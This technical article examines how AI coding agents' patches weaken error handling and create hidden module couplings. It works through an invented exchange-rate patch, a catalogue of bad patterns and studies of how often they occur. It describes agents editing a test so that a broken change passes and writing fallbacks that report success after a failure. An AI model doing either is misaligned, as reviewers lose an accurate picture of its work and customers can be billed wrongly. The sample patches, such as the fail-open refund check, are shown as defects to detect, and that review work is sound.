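# Weakened error handling and hidden module couplings in AI-generated patches, and how to detect them

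## Error contracts, module dependencies and an example patch

An AI coding agent is a program, built on a large language model, that takes a description of a programming task, edits the files of a software project and submits the edits for approval. The edits form a patch, or diff, which shows the lines removed and the lines added. An agent's patch can fix the reported problem, read well and pass the project's tests, and still do two kinds of damage that are easy to overlook. It may weaken error handling, so that the program stops reporting some failures and continues with wrong values. It may also create a hidden coupling, which is a dependency between two parts of the program that a reader can't see from the changed lines alone. Programmers made both mistakes long before agents existed, and neither requires bad intent, but agents now write so many patches that checking them before they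 become part of the program matters more than it did.

### From issue to merged patch

Much of the public evidence about agents comes from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Work there often starts with an issue, a written bug report or request. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a developer can assign an issue to the company's agent, which works in its own temporary environment. There it can read and change the code and run the project's automated tests and linters (programs that scan code for suspicious patterns without running it). It then opens one pull request for the task. As Treude and Baltes (2026) explain in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, a pull request combines a proposed branch and its diff with a discussion and a merge button, which makes the patch part of the program.

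An agent pull request is a patch that an AI coding agent wrote and submitted for review. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collected 932,791 of them from five agents, up to August 2025. The monthly count has since grown to many times that total. Treude and Baltes cite a GitHub figure of more than 17 million a month, which they date to June 2026, while the page of the podcast AI & I gives 17 million for March.

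Tests and review come before the merge. A test runs part of the program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. In a review, someone other than the author reads the diff and can comment, ask for changes or approve it. GitHub adds two safeguards for its agent. By default, the project's automated workflows do not run until a person approves them. If the project requires approvals, one from the developer who requested the patch does not count.

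Many projects require no approval. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and found no recorded review on 61.4% of them. Of those with a recorded review, 58.8% were reviewed only by AI tools. When no review is recorded, a developer may still have read the changes in a conversation with the agent without commenting on the pull request.

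### How a function reports failure

A function is a named piece of code that other code can call. If it fails, it has to signal this to its caller, which in C it usually does with a special return value. For example, `malloc`, which requests memory, returns NULL when it gets none, and the caller has to check for that. Since `malloc` rarely fails, developers often omit the check, according to *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an essay by an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS). When `malloc` does fail, the program then continues with an unusable value.

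Python and many other languages use exceptions instead. A function raises an exception, an object whose type names the kind of failure, and normal execution stops at that line. According to *Errors and Exceptions* in the Python documentation, if the line is inside a `try` block with a handler for that type (an `except` clause), the handler runs and the program continues after it. Otherwise, the exception passes up to the caller, then to the caller's caller, and so on. If nothing handles it, the program stops with an error message, whereas forgetting to check a return value does not itself produce an error.

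A narrow handler such as `except ValueError` catches one family of errors, while a broad handler such as `except Exception` catches almost everything, including errors caused by mistakes in the program itself, such as a misspelt variable name. The Python documentation advises programmers to name the types they mean to handle and to let unexpected ones pass. It says the most common way to handle `Exception` is to log the error and then raise it again, so that the caller can still act on it. A handler that logs the error but neither raises it again nor deals with the failure in some other way has swallowed it, and the caller receives what looks like an ordinary result. Failures can be lost in other ways, but the example below uses a broad handler.

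A function's error contract is its promise to callers about which exceptions, error values or statuses they may receive when it fails. In Python the contract is mostly informal. A function's signature does not list the exceptions it can raise, and the Python Wiki refers programmers to a class's documentation to find out what the class can raise. In practice, part of the contract is in that documentation, if anyone wrote it, and part is implied by the handlers that callers have written in reliance on it. Python does not check whether a code change breaks the contract.

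The failure path is the code that runs only when something has gone wrong. It rarely runs in daily use or in tests. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Moran (2026) found that error-handling code was the most consistently under-tested part of agents' changes in both languages examined, Java and Python.

### Carrying on or stopping

After a failure, a program can fail soft, which means continuing with a degraded result, or fail closed, which means stopping or refusing. The official US definition, in NIST's *fail soft* (a glossary entry of the US standards institute), is narrower than everyday usage and refers to shutting down the affected functions that are "non-essential". NIST's related term for failing closed is *fail secure*, which means ending system functions in a way that prevents loss of the secure state, even if the failure still damages something.

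Which of the two is right depends on the system's purpose. A shop's product page that cannot obtain a delivery estimate should leave the estimate out and go on selling. A payment that fails halfway should not go through at all, because a partial payment is worse than none. A working draft by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22/WG 23 (2016), a standards group on programming languages, also bases the choice on the system's purpose, so a cryptographic system that detects a fault should keep its security at the maximum, possibly by denying service. Bad choices of this kind now fall under "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", a category in a widely used list of web application risks, as recorded in CWE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*. According to Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025), a vendor's summary, the category covers programs that fail to prevent an unusual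 situation, fail to notice it or respond to it badly.

The delivery estimate example has a real precedent, which AWS recounts. Around 2001, Amazon began to show shipping speeds for all products on its website. The web servers got the speeds from a supply-chain database through a cache, a store of recent answers kept on each server. The engineers also wrote a fallback so that if the cache failed, the server would query the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every web server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. No pages loaded, and fulfilment centres worldwide stopped because they relied on the same database. Without the fallback, the cache failure would only have removed the shipping speeds from the website.

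People wrote that code, and the account comes from the company itself. The case is still useful because the code looked like an ordinary precaution, and its worst effect was on a part of the business that the code did not refer to.

### Modules and coupling

A module is a named unit of a program with its own purpose. In Python it is usually one file. To use the contents of another module, a programmer imports it with a line such as `import rates`, and the importing module then depends on the imported one. Coupling is the degree to which one module relies on another, so that a change or fault in the second can alter how the first behaves. Some coupling is unavoidable, and an import at least makes it visible in the code. Modules can also depend on each other without an import, through a shared database, as at Amazon, or through the order in which two jobs run.

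The direction of a dependency also matters. If the billing module imports the exchange rates module, a programmer can change billing without thinking about exchange rates, but not once the rates module also relies on billing.

### The example patch

The following program, its patch and its figures are invented. A company runs one long-lived program that produces a nightly report and then the invoices. Both jobs call `rates.get_rate`, which asks an outside feed for the dollar value of one unit of a currency. The function can raise three exceptions: `Timeout` when the feed does not answer within five seconds, `RateUnavailable` when the feed has no rate for that currency, and `ValueError` when the answer is not a number. The report catches `RateUnavailable` and prints "no rate" on the line concerned. Billing catches it too, and holds the invoice until someone has looked at it:

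```python
# billing/invoices.py
try:
    rate = rates.get_rate(invoice.currency)
except RateUnavailable:
    hold(invoice)
else:
    send(invoice, invoice.amount * rate)
```

Neither job catches `Timeout`. One night the feed is slow, and a developer files an issue about timeouts crashing the nightly report. An agent submits this patch in response.

```diff
 # rates.py
+import logging
+import billing.cache

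 def get_rate(currency):
-    reply = feed.fetch(currency, timeout=5)
-    if reply.missing:
-        raise RateUnavailable(currency)
-    return float(reply.text)
+    try:
+        reply = feed.fetch(currency, timeout=5)
+        if reply.missing:
+            raise RateUnavailable(currency)
+        return float(reply.text)
+    except Exception as exc:
+        logging.warning("No rate for %s: %s", currency, exc)
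+        return billing.cache.LAST_RATES.get(currency, 1.0)
```

The report no longer crashes, so the patch does what the issue asked for. The patch's last line looks up the currency in `LAST_RATES`, the billing module's table of recently used rates, and returns 1.0 if the table has no entry for it.

The first defect is the broad handler, which catches the other two exceptions as well as the timeout. The line that raises `RateUnavailable` is still there, so the contract looks intact, but the handler a few lines below catches that exception before it can leave the function. As a result, `get_rate` always returns a number, and a caller cannot tell a real rate from a substitute.

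The second defect is the dependence on billing's table. That table is empty when the program starts, and billing fills it as the last step of its job, so what `get_rate` returns during a failure depends on whether a billing job has already run since the last restart. The diff shows the import, but it doesn't show when the table is filled or that billing already imports `rates`. The two modules now depend on each other.

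Suppose the feed fails on the first night after a restart, and billing has an invoice for 100,000 yen. At the true rate of 0.0067 dollars per yen, the customer owes 670 dollars. Because the table is empty, `get_rate` returns 1.0 and billing sends an invoice for 100,000 dollars, about 149 times the correct amount. Someone would probably notice that error. An invoice in a currency worth 1.08 dollars would be about 7% too low, and might go unnoticed for a long time.

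Billing had a handler that protected against this by holding the invoice. The handler is still in the program, but no exception from `get_rate` will ever reach it. The patch does not touch the handler's file, so a reviewer who reads only the diff sees both defects but not the code they disable. Reviewers do sometimes look further. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests named an existing item outside the change, though the automatic method used for the count misses many such references.

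A sound fix is shorter:

```diff
 def get_rate(currency):
-    reply = feed.fetch(currency, timeout=5)
+    try:
+        reply = feed.fetch(currency, timeout=5)
+    except Timeout as exc:
+        raise RateUnavailable(currency) from exc
     if reply.missing:
         raise RateUnavailable(currency)
     return float(reply.text)
```

It turns a timeout into the exception that both callers already handle. `from exc` attaches the original timeout to the new exception, so a developer reading the error message can find the cause. The `try` block holds only the call that can time out, and nothing is imported from billing. With an empty table, the three versions treat the yen invoice as follows.

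| What the feed does | Original code | Agent's patch | Sound fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 0.0067 | Bills $670 | Bills $670 | Bills $670 |
| Has no yen rate | Holds the invoice | Bills $100,000 | Holds the invoice |
| Times out | Billing job crashes | Bills $100,000 | Holds the invoice |
| Sends text that is not a number | Billing job crashes | Bills $100,000 | Billing job crashes |

The crash in the last row is deliberate, because a non-numeric reply suggests that the feed has changed its format, and a developer should find out that night.

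Part of what the agent did is defensible. For a report that managers skim, yesterday's rate with a note beside it may well be better than "no rate", and a programmer could add that to the report module. But `get_rate` cannot detect which job is calling it, and the two jobs need the same failure handled differently. AWS prefers to let the calling system handle the failure where possible, and the sound fix does the same. This fix does change the error contract, because `Timeout` no longer leaves the function. A caller that caught `Timeout` in order to retry would stop retrying. The invented program has no such caller, but a developer could only know that by searching the files outside the diff.

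## Ways a patch weakens error handling

The example patch stopped the nightly report from crashing by hiding the error. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a bug taxonomy that separates an "unhandled exception", an expected error that the program fails to deal with, from a "silent exception", where the error handling itself masks or swallows the error. The nightly report had an unhandled exception, and the agent's patch replaced it with a silent one, which is worse because people notice when a job stops.

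Each pattern below makes the same trade, mostly in fewer than six lines. The snippets are invented unless the text names a source. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide to one of its coding models, recommends a prompt that forbids several of these patterns, namely broad catches, silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks". OpenAI evidently thinks the instruction helps the model, but the prompt does not show how often the model would do these things without it.

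### Wider handlers and default values

Billing holds an invoice when `get_rate` raises `RateUnavailable`. A patch could widen that handler:

```diff
 try:
     rate = rates.get_rate(invoice.currency)
-except RateUnavailable:
+except Exception:
     hold(invoice)
```

The new handler catches not only missing rates but also the `ValueError` for a reply that is not a number, and mistakes in the program itself. This looks safer because billing now holds the invoice whatever goes wrong, so no customer gets a wrong bill. But if the feed changes its format, billing holds every foreign invoice, and to the staff who check them, the failures look like missing rates. The original code would have crashed on the first one, with an error message giving the line number.

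*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a similar fault that reached production in Wu's personal-assistant system, which has about 40 scheduled jobs. An automated tool inserted a line into eight of the system's scripts but left out the import that the line needed. All eight scripts raised a `NameError`, but a guard that let them continue after errors caught it and skipped the new validation each time. The tests and syntax checks still passed.

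A broad handler is sometimes right. A scheduler that runs unrelated jobs may need one so that a fault in one job does not stop the rest, provided that the handler marks the job as failed and keeps the error.

An error can also disappear without any handler:

```diff
-tax = TAX_RATES[country]
+tax = TAX_RATES.get(country, 0)
```

The old line raises a `KeyError` if the table has no entry for the country. The new line returns 0, so the caller cannot tell a country with no sales tax from one that somebody forgot to enter. The change looks reasonable because programmers use `.get` with a default all the time, often correctly. In a program that counts words, for example, a word that has not yet appeared does have a count of zero.

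Assistants tend to give this kind of answer when asked to stop a crash, even when no change to the code can supply the missing data. hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) summarises a magazine article by Jamie Twiss, who asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix a program that read a column its data did not contain. Older versions tended to point out the missing column or add defensive checks. Twiss complains that assistants have since moved from obvious failures towards code that runs cleanly but is subtly wrong, though the test was small.

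The substitute may be an action instead of a value. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) shows a diff of a small program that an agent uses to mine gravel in a game. The old version called the system's own `mineBlock` routine if it could find it, and otherwise dug the block directly. According to the paper, digging directly bypassed the routine's contract and kept failures from propagating. The revised version throws an error when `mineBlock` is missing.

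### Success after a failed write, and the two meanings of `None`

A function that saves something usually promises its caller that the data is safe once it returns. This patch breaks the promise:

```diff
 def record_payment(payment):
-    db.insert("payments", payment)
+    try:
+        db.insert("payments", payment)
+    except Exception as exc:
+        logging.warning("Payment not saved: %s", exc)
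     return {"status": "ok"}
```

If the database is down, the caller still receives "ok", thanks the customer and never retries. The log entry makes the patch look careful and would help a developer who already suspects a problem, but the caller doesn't check the log. The same change is easier to defend when the write is an audit record, because stopping a sale over a logging fault seems excessive, though a company that must be able to prove what it did may prefer to stop. Wu reports a milder case in which a weekly review job always recorded in its status file that the language model had worked, whether or not it had.

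Another patch makes one return value stand for two situations:

```diff
 def find_customer(email):
-    return db.find_one("customers", email=email)
+    try:
+        return db.find_one("customers", email=email)
+    except DatabaseError:
+        return None
```

Before the change, `None` meant only that the customer did not exist, but now it can also mean that the database did not answer. A sign-up page that creates an account whenever it gets `None` will create duplicate accounts during an outage. The patch is tempting because callers already handle `None`, so no caller needs to change, and because the handler catches only a narrow set of exceptions.

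In the longest silent failure that Wu records, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days because macOS denied the scheduled job access. The same restriction silently blocked some of the diagnostic tools that the operators used to investigate. Those tools returned nothing, which the diagnosis recorded as normal. Wu's tools now record "access denied" as a separate result.

### Ignored error values in Go and Rust

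Go functions usually report an error as an extra return value, which the caller compares with `nil`, Go's value for "nothing". An underscore throws the value away:

```diff
-rate, err := getRate(invoice.Currency)
-if err != nil {
-    return hold(invoice)
-}
+rate, _ := getRate(invoice.Currency)
 return send(invoice, invoice.Amount*rate)
```

By convention, a Go function that fails returns zero alongside the error, so if the call fails, this version sends an invoice for a zero amount. The new code is shorter, and the underscore is the usual way in Go to discard an unneeded value. The underscore also satisfies the compiler, which rejects unused local variables.

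Rust wraps the outcome in a type called `Result`, which holds either a value or an error, and a caller has to unwrap it before using the value. That makes forgetting harder, but ignoring the error on purpose takes one call:

```diff
-let rate = get_rate(&invoice.currency)?;
+let rate = get_rate(&invoice.currency).unwrap_or(1.0);
```

Rust's `?` operator passes an error up to the caller. `unwrap_or(1.0)` instead replaces the error with 1.0, and in the example patch it is the second way that a single expression handles a missing rate. When the program doesn't need the result of a write, `let _ = save(&invoice);` discards any error and silences the compiler's warning about the unused result.

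### Removed and loosened checks

A validation check rejects bad input, and a permission check rejects people who may not do something. Both can be the direct cause of the symptom in an issue, and then removing them fixes the issue. Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniCode*, collected wrong patches for a benchmark of coding agents, and one of their categories covers patches that remove or invert a safeguard. Their examples include deleted checks named `is_active` and `has_usable_password`. In a password-reset function, such a deletion could look like this:

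```diff
 def accounts_to_reset(email):
     for user in accounts_with(email):
-        if user.is_active and user.has_usable_password():
-            yield user
+        yield user
```

This patch resolves an issue reporting that a user never receives the reset email, but it also sends reset links for accounts that an administrator has disabled. The caller gets a longer list and no other sign of the change. The wrong patches in *OmniCode* came from small, older models, and for some of them the researchers instructed a model to plant a bug, so they illustrate the damage but don't show how often current agents cause it.

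A loosened check is harder to spot because it is still there. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) has models write error checks to satisfy a test that expects an exception. In one case, a video post may contain either embed code or a video file, but not both. The original program refuses a file whenever `embed` is not null, while the version that Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B wrote makes an exception for an empty string. In simplified form:

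```diff
-if (embed != null) throw error;
+if (embed != null && !embed.isEmpty()) throw error;
```

The test set `embed` to the word "something", which both versions reject. The paper suggests that the model had learned three common ways to check for an unset string (null, empty, or only spaces), and the test did not show which one was right. Overly lenient checks were the most common type of false positive in its results. Sonwane and colleagues list a related mistake, in which code treats `None` as the only empty value and overlooks the empty string. A reader needs to know the rule, not just the code, to tell which version is correct.

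The most serious variant leaves the permission rules alone and changes what happens when the program cannot consult them:

```diff
 def may_refund(user):
-    return permissions.allows(user, "refund")
+    try:
+        return permissions.allows(user, "refund")
+    except ConnectionError:
+        logging.warning("Permission service down")
+        return True
```

A permission check has three possible outcomes: allowed, not allowed and unknown. The patch keeps the refund desk working during an outage by treating "unknown" as "allowed", so everyone can issue refunds while the permission service is unreachable. The handler catches a single exception type and logs the problem, but neither precaution prevents this. The patch creates a security defect as well as a reliability problem because someone can exploit it on purpose. An attacker can flood the permission service with requests until it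 stops responding, or wait for an ordinary outage, without needing a stolen password or a flaw in the permission rules.

When the code returns `False`, honest staff cannot issue refunds either. A company that cannot accept that could let a supervisor approve refunds by hand, but whoever is responsible for refunds should make that decision. Programmers call the permissive behaviour "failing open". Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, a vendor's guide, includes it in the category that CWE lists as "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions". The category covers 24 types of weakness, and Authgear notes that many of them were once treated as only code quality problems.

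A check may also depend on where the program runs. A line such as `if os.environ.get("APP_ENV") != "production": return True` lets developers skip the login on their test machines. If nobody sets `APP_ENV` on a new production server, the program skips the check there too.

### Start-up that continues and retries that repeat a write

A program that cannot read its configuration should normally refuse to start. This one starts anyway:

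```diff
 def start():
-    config = load_config("billing.toml")
+    try:
+        config = load_config("billing.toml")
+    except FileNotFoundError:
+        config = {}
     serve(config)
```

Developers often run a program without a full configuration, so the patch is convenient for them, and operators see a running service. The failure comes later, perhaps when the first invoice needs a setting that isn't there, and by then nothing shows that a missing file caused it. Wu describes a component that looked for a registry file in three places, all wrong on the production machine. It logged the fallback, but nobody read that line, and the component ran for five days without the filtering that the file was supposed to control.

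Retrying after a timeout is good practice for reading data. For a write, it depends on whether the operation is idempotent, which means that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an address is idempotent, while charging a card is not:

```diff
 def charge(card, amount):
-    return gateway.charge(card, amount)
+    for attempt in range(3):
+        try:
+            return gateway.charge(card, amount)
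+        except Timeout:
+            continue
+    raise PaymentFailed(card)
```

A timeout means that no answer arrived in time, but the payment company may already have charged the card. If the second attempt succeeds, the customer may have been charged twice, although the caller receives only one success. If all three attempts time out, the caller receives `PaymentFailed`, even though the card may have been charged as many as three times. The usual remedy is to send the same unique identifier with every attempt, so that the payment company can recognise a repeat, and to report the outcome as unknown when no answer arrives.

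### Tests that change to match

An existing test may catch any of these patches, and then an agent can make the build pass by editing the test. Suppose the exchange rate program had a test in which the feed offers no rate for a made-up currency:

```diff
 def test_missing_rate():
-    with pytest.raises(RateUnavailable):
-        get_rate("XXX")
+    assert get_rate("XXX") is not None
```

The old test passes only if `get_rate` raises `RateUnavailable`, so the example patch would fail it. The new test passes if `get_rate` returns any number, even a wrong one. Changing the test doesn't directly affect callers, but it removes the project's written record of the error contract, and the next programmer to read the tests will conclude that `get_rate` always returns a rate. Sonwane and colleagues include altering tests to match a broken implementation among their categories of wrong patches. But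 changing a test is correct when someone has decided to change the contract. The diff looks the same either way, so reviewers have to find the reason in the issue or the discussion.

### AIRA's checks and failure truthfulness

Most of these patches damage what *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), a single-author preprint, calls "failure truthfulness". A program has this property if anyone who sees its results can tell whether it really succeeded or failed. This is separate from correctness. A function that returns the right answer whenever its database works still lacks failure truthfulness if it reports success when the database is down.

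AIRA (AI-Induced Risk Audit) is a list of 15 checks with an open-source scanner. Eleven of the checks concern error handling in the sense used here.

| AIRA check | What it looks for | Example above |
|---|---|---|
| C01 Success Integrity | Success returned after a critical failure | Unsaved payment |
| C02 Audit / Evidence Integrity | Silent loss of audit records | Unsaved audit record |
| C03 Broad Exception Suppression | Swallowed exceptions | Widened handler |
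| C04 Distributed Fallback | Fallbacks scattered through the code | Default tax rate |
| C05 Bypass / Override Paths | Flags or overrides that disable safeguards | Removed checks, in part |
| C06 Ambiguous Return Contracts | `None` for both absence and failure | Customer lookup |
| C09 Environment-Dependent Safety | Weaker safeguards in development or staging | `APP_ENV` |
| C10 Startup Integrity | Start-up that continues after a failure | Missing configuration |
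| C13 Confidence Misrepresentation | Degraded output with no sign of it | Substitute exchange rate |
| C14 Test Coverage Asymmetry | Fewer tests for failures than for successes | Relaxed test, in part |
| C15 Retry / Idempotency Drift | Retried writes with no protection against repeats | Card charge |

Of the other four, C08 is borderline because it looks for unsupervised background tasks, whose errors may have no caller to reach. C07 covers parallel pieces of logic that drift apart, C11 covers random variation in decisions, and C12 covers outputs that nobody can trace to a source. The scanner marks C07 and C12 "unknown" and leaves them to human reviewers. Parris advises treating "unknown" as a provisional failure in systems that must fail closed.

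Parris illustrates C01 with a function that catches a failed write and returns "ok", the same status it returns after a successful write. Parris labels this function "AI-typical" and a version that raises an error "human-typical". Those labels express Parris's hypothesis and are not a finding about the two snippets. Parris's scans did find more high-severity warnings per file in code attributed to AI than in human code, but a warning marks a pattern that may not be a defect.

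The catalogue misses some patterns because the scanner reads only the current version of Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files. It does not cover Go's underscore or Rust's `unwrap_or`. A deleted permission check leaves nothing in the new file to match, and a relaxed assertion looks like any other assertion. Both changes are visible in the diff, which includes the old lines.

The scanner's fixed severity ratings are another weakness. It always rates C01 findings high, and it always rates C04 findings low because a fallback may be acceptable in context. But the harm depends on the caller, as with the substitute exchange rate in the report and in billing. Parris recommends reading some findings together. For instance, a swallowed exception (C03) in a function that then returns success (C01) often means that the code completely hides a failure.

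### How causes get lost between layers

An error often passes through several programs before a person sees it, and each may drop some of the explanation. In Wu's system, an evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which means only that one server got a bad reply from another. The digest failed because daytime jobs had used up the backup model provider's free quota after the system stopped using the main provider. The backup provider's reply included this cause, but an adapter wrapped the reply in a 502 error, a second program read only the error's short text and not its body, and the client cut that text down to a number and a phrase. Each step was reasonable by itself, but together they removed the information the operator needed to fix the problem.

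The `from exc` in the sound fix preserves the cause only within one Python program. To preserve it across a network call, the sending program has to copy the cause into its reply, and the receiving program has to read it.

Error text can also end up where data belongs. In another of Wu's incidents, a logging function wrote its messages to the same output stream as the results. A cache filled with "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON", and a language model tasked with finding signals across subjects in a collection of notes wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. The user received it as a routine digest. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". The main fix was a single redirection that sent the log messages to the error stream.

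Even the checks meant to reveal such problems can fail silently. Wu's system had 827 checks on its own rules, each with a piece of code to run. The program that ran them read that code from one field of a configuration file, but 67 checks had it in a field with a different name. For those 67, the program ran `exec("")`, which does nothing and raises no error, so they all passed for months. The operators found out when they deliberately broke a rule to test a new check and the check still passed.

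Wu discloses that Claude, Anthropic's model, helped build the system and its checks through a coding agent, but does not say whether an AI wrote the faulty code. The case shows how such a fault works, but it is not evidence that agents produce it more often than people do.

Wu sorts 22 incidents from eight weeks into five classes according to how the error escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | An example |
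|---|---|---|
| A. Quirk of the operating environment | 1, plus 6 lesser events | macOS lacks a command that a protective wrapper needs, so every tool appears unavailable |
| B. Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | The registry file in an unexpected place |
| C. Error swallowed or stripped of its cause | 5 | The 502 message |
| D. Fabrication by a language model | 4 | The invented platform crisis |
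| E. Forgotten operational step or blind diagnostic tool | 8 | A finished job that nobody added to the schedule |

Only class C is defined by error handling, but the patterns in this section also appear in other classes. The five-day fallback is in class B, the false status file in class D, and the empty diagnostic output in class E. Wu distinguishes between what triggers an incident, what spreads it and what conceals it. Weakened error handling mostly conceals incidents. The counts come from one system, and its two operators, Wu and Claude, sorted the incidents without an independent check. Wu included only failures that had gone unnoticed for a while, so the table can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

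### When a fallback is legitimate

Parris concedes that some code is designed to continue after a failure, and a reviewer who objected to every fallback would soon lose the team's patience. Two questions separate most legitimate fallbacks from the rest: can the caller tell that the result is degraded, and did anyone request the fallback in the issue or specification, or did the person responsible for the feature decide on it?

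The shop page that leaves out a delivery estimate passes on both counts if the shop has decided to sell without one. The example patch fails on both. `get_rate` returns a plain number whether or not the rate is real, so its caller can't tell the difference, and the request in the issue was for a report that doesn't crash, not for billing customers at invented rates. The logged warning doesn't fix the first problem because a log line can go unread, as one did during Wu's five-day fallback.

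With the sound fix in place, a developer could still give the report yesterday's rates:

```python
# report/display_rates.py
def rate_for_display(currency):
    """Return a rate and whether it is current."""
    try:
        return rates.get_rate(currency), True
    except RateUnavailable:
        if currency not in yesterday:
            raise
        return yesterday[currency], False
```

The second value determines whether the report prints a note beside the rate. If yesterday's table has no entry, the exception propagates and the report prints "no rate" as before. The fallback is in the report module, so billing never receives an old rate through `get_rate`. Managers still have to decide whether they want yesterday's rates.

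The two answers can differ. A patch may clearly mark degraded results that nobody requested, in which case the reviewer should ask about them before merging. Or a product manager may have asked for a page that "always shows a price" without considering that another program reads the price from that page. That program can't distinguish a real price from a substitute, so the patch needs a marker that both people and the program can read.

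A marker also has to be hard to ignore. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested this with AI agents that got their data from APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from one another. Of 15 public research APIs, 11 silently accepted at least one plausible mistake, for example by ignoring a filter with a misspelt name. When the agents received such a result with a warning attached, 70.1% of their answers were still wrong. A short instruction that allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer reduced that to 18.2%, and withholding the value reduced it to 1.7%.

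Those callers were language models, whereas ordinary code does exactly what its programmer wrote. But the programmer can overlook a marker too. `rate_for_display` relies on the report's author to use the second value, which is acceptable when the worst outcome is a missing note. For billing, an exception is better, because code that doesn't handle it stops before sending the invoice.

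## How often error handling is weakened, and possible causes

The patterns in the previous section are harder to count across thousands of files than to recognise in a six-line example, because a scanner usually can't determine what the callers need or what the people responsible for the code intended. The comparisons of AI and human code below therefore count tool warnings, and different tools detect different things.

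### AIRA's comparison of files

Parris used the AIRA scanner to compare 955 files attributed to agents with 955 human files, matched by language and file size. The agent files came from AIDev, a collection of agent pull requests, and the human files came from pull requests with no sign of AI use. The scanner produced 1.8 times as many high-severity warnings on the agent files as on the human files (415 against 231, or 0.435 against 0.242 per file). The gap was smaller for medium-severity warnings (716 against 617), and the low-severity counts were nearly equal (65 against 66).

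An earlier pilot, with 300 files on each side, had given a weaker result. The table shows high-severity warnings per file in both.

| Language | Agent files (955) | Human files (955) | Agent files, pilot (300) | Human files, pilot (300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.682 | 0.367 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Python | 0.293 | 0.129 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| TypeScript | 0.319 | 0.224 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| All | 0.435 | 0.242 | 0.267 | 0.203 |

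In the pilot, the human warning rate for TypeScript was higher than the agent rate, but a single file accounted for 22 of the 32 human warnings, and without it the human rate falls to 0.10. The two rates for Python were about the same. For the larger comparison, Parris built a better human sample, with files from 279 projects instead of 21, and Python then had the widest ratio of the three languages. The better sample doesn't explain that change, because the human rate for Python barely moved while the agent rate rose from 0.11 to 0.293, even though both sets of agent files came from AIDev. A result that depends this much on the choice of agent files needs a margin of error, and Parris gives none. The agent files in the larger comparison also came from only 135 projects, about seven files each, so a few projects with high warning rates could have raised the average.

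Parris also breaks the larger comparison down by check:

| AIRA check | Failures, agent files | Failures, human files |
|---|---|---|
| C03 Broad Exception Suppression | 263 | 185 |
| C09 Environment-Dependent Safety | 23 | 13 |
| C08 Unsupervised Background Tasks | 80 | 96 |
| C13 Confidence Misrepresentation | 43 | 45 |
| C04 Distributed Fallback | 33 | 35 |
| C06 Ambiguous Return Contracts | 30 | 32 |

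The clearest gap between the agent and human files is in swallowed exceptions. If each file was counted once per check regardless of how many warnings it received, as is probably the case, 28% of the agent files and 19% of the human files failed this check (C03). The two groups were about level on fallbacks, ambiguous return values and unmarked degraded results, and the human files did worse on background tasks.

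Every figure in the preprint counts hits from Parris's own scanner, and Parris does not report checking a sample of them by hand. Parris also could not match the files by what they do. A file that calls outside services needs more error handling than one that formats dates, so if agents work more often on files that call outside services, their code will trigger more warnings even if they handle errors the same way people do. The comparison is moderate evidence that agents swallow exceptions more often than people do, but weak evidence for any particular ratio.

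### CodeRabbit's comparison of pull requests

For *Our new report* (2025), CodeRabbit examined 470 open-source pull requests, 320 with AI input and 150 that it treated as human-written. It found 10.83 issues per pull request in the AI group and 6.45 in the human group. Gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in the AI group. CodeRabbit sells an AI code review tool, so it benefits if developers worry about AI-written patches.

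That last figure refers to gaps in error handling, though accounts of it disagree. CodeRabbit's own summary explains that AI code often omits null checks, early returns and thorough exception logic, and Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* also describes the finding as a near-doubling of gaps. Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, which CodeRabbit sponsored, seems to have reversed the finding when it says AI pull requests are "almost twice as likely to check for errors".

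A missing check usually leads to an unhandled exception rather than a silent failure. CodeRabbit's figure therefore measures something different from what Parris counted, and it doesn't show that AI code fails silently. Both findings could be true of the same agent, which might leave out a handler where the program needs one and write too broad a handler elsewhere.

CodeRabbit inferred AI involvement from signals in the pull requests and says it cannot guarantee that the human group was free of AI code. AI code in that group would probably make the real difference look smaller. The published rates are per pull request, not per line, so the difference could look larger if the AI patches were longer. According to a CodeRabbit press release, the analysis used Poisson rate ratios with 95% confidence intervals. A plain Poisson model assumes that issues occur independently at a steady rate. With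 an average of 10.83 issues per AI pull request, about one in ten should then have more than 15, but Help Net Security reports that the top tenth began at 26. When counts vary that much more than the model allows, its confidence intervals are too narrow.

### Human code and older models

A third study, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), compares 507,044 human-written functions from public projects with versions that three older models each wrote from the functions' descriptions. It uses linters, Pylint for Python and PMD for Java, so it also counts warnings.

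Warnings for catching a generic exception were among the most frequent in the human Java code, with 9,749 hits in 221,795 functions. In the human Python code, a frequent warning, with 10,108 hits, was for raising a new exception without attaching the original (the sound fix attaches it with `from exc`). The paper lists neither among the models' most frequent warnings. The models' code mostly drew warnings for unused arguments and variables and for leftover print statements. One model, DeepSeek-Coder, also often printed an error's details to the console, which Java programmers commonly do inside a handler that then lets the program continue.

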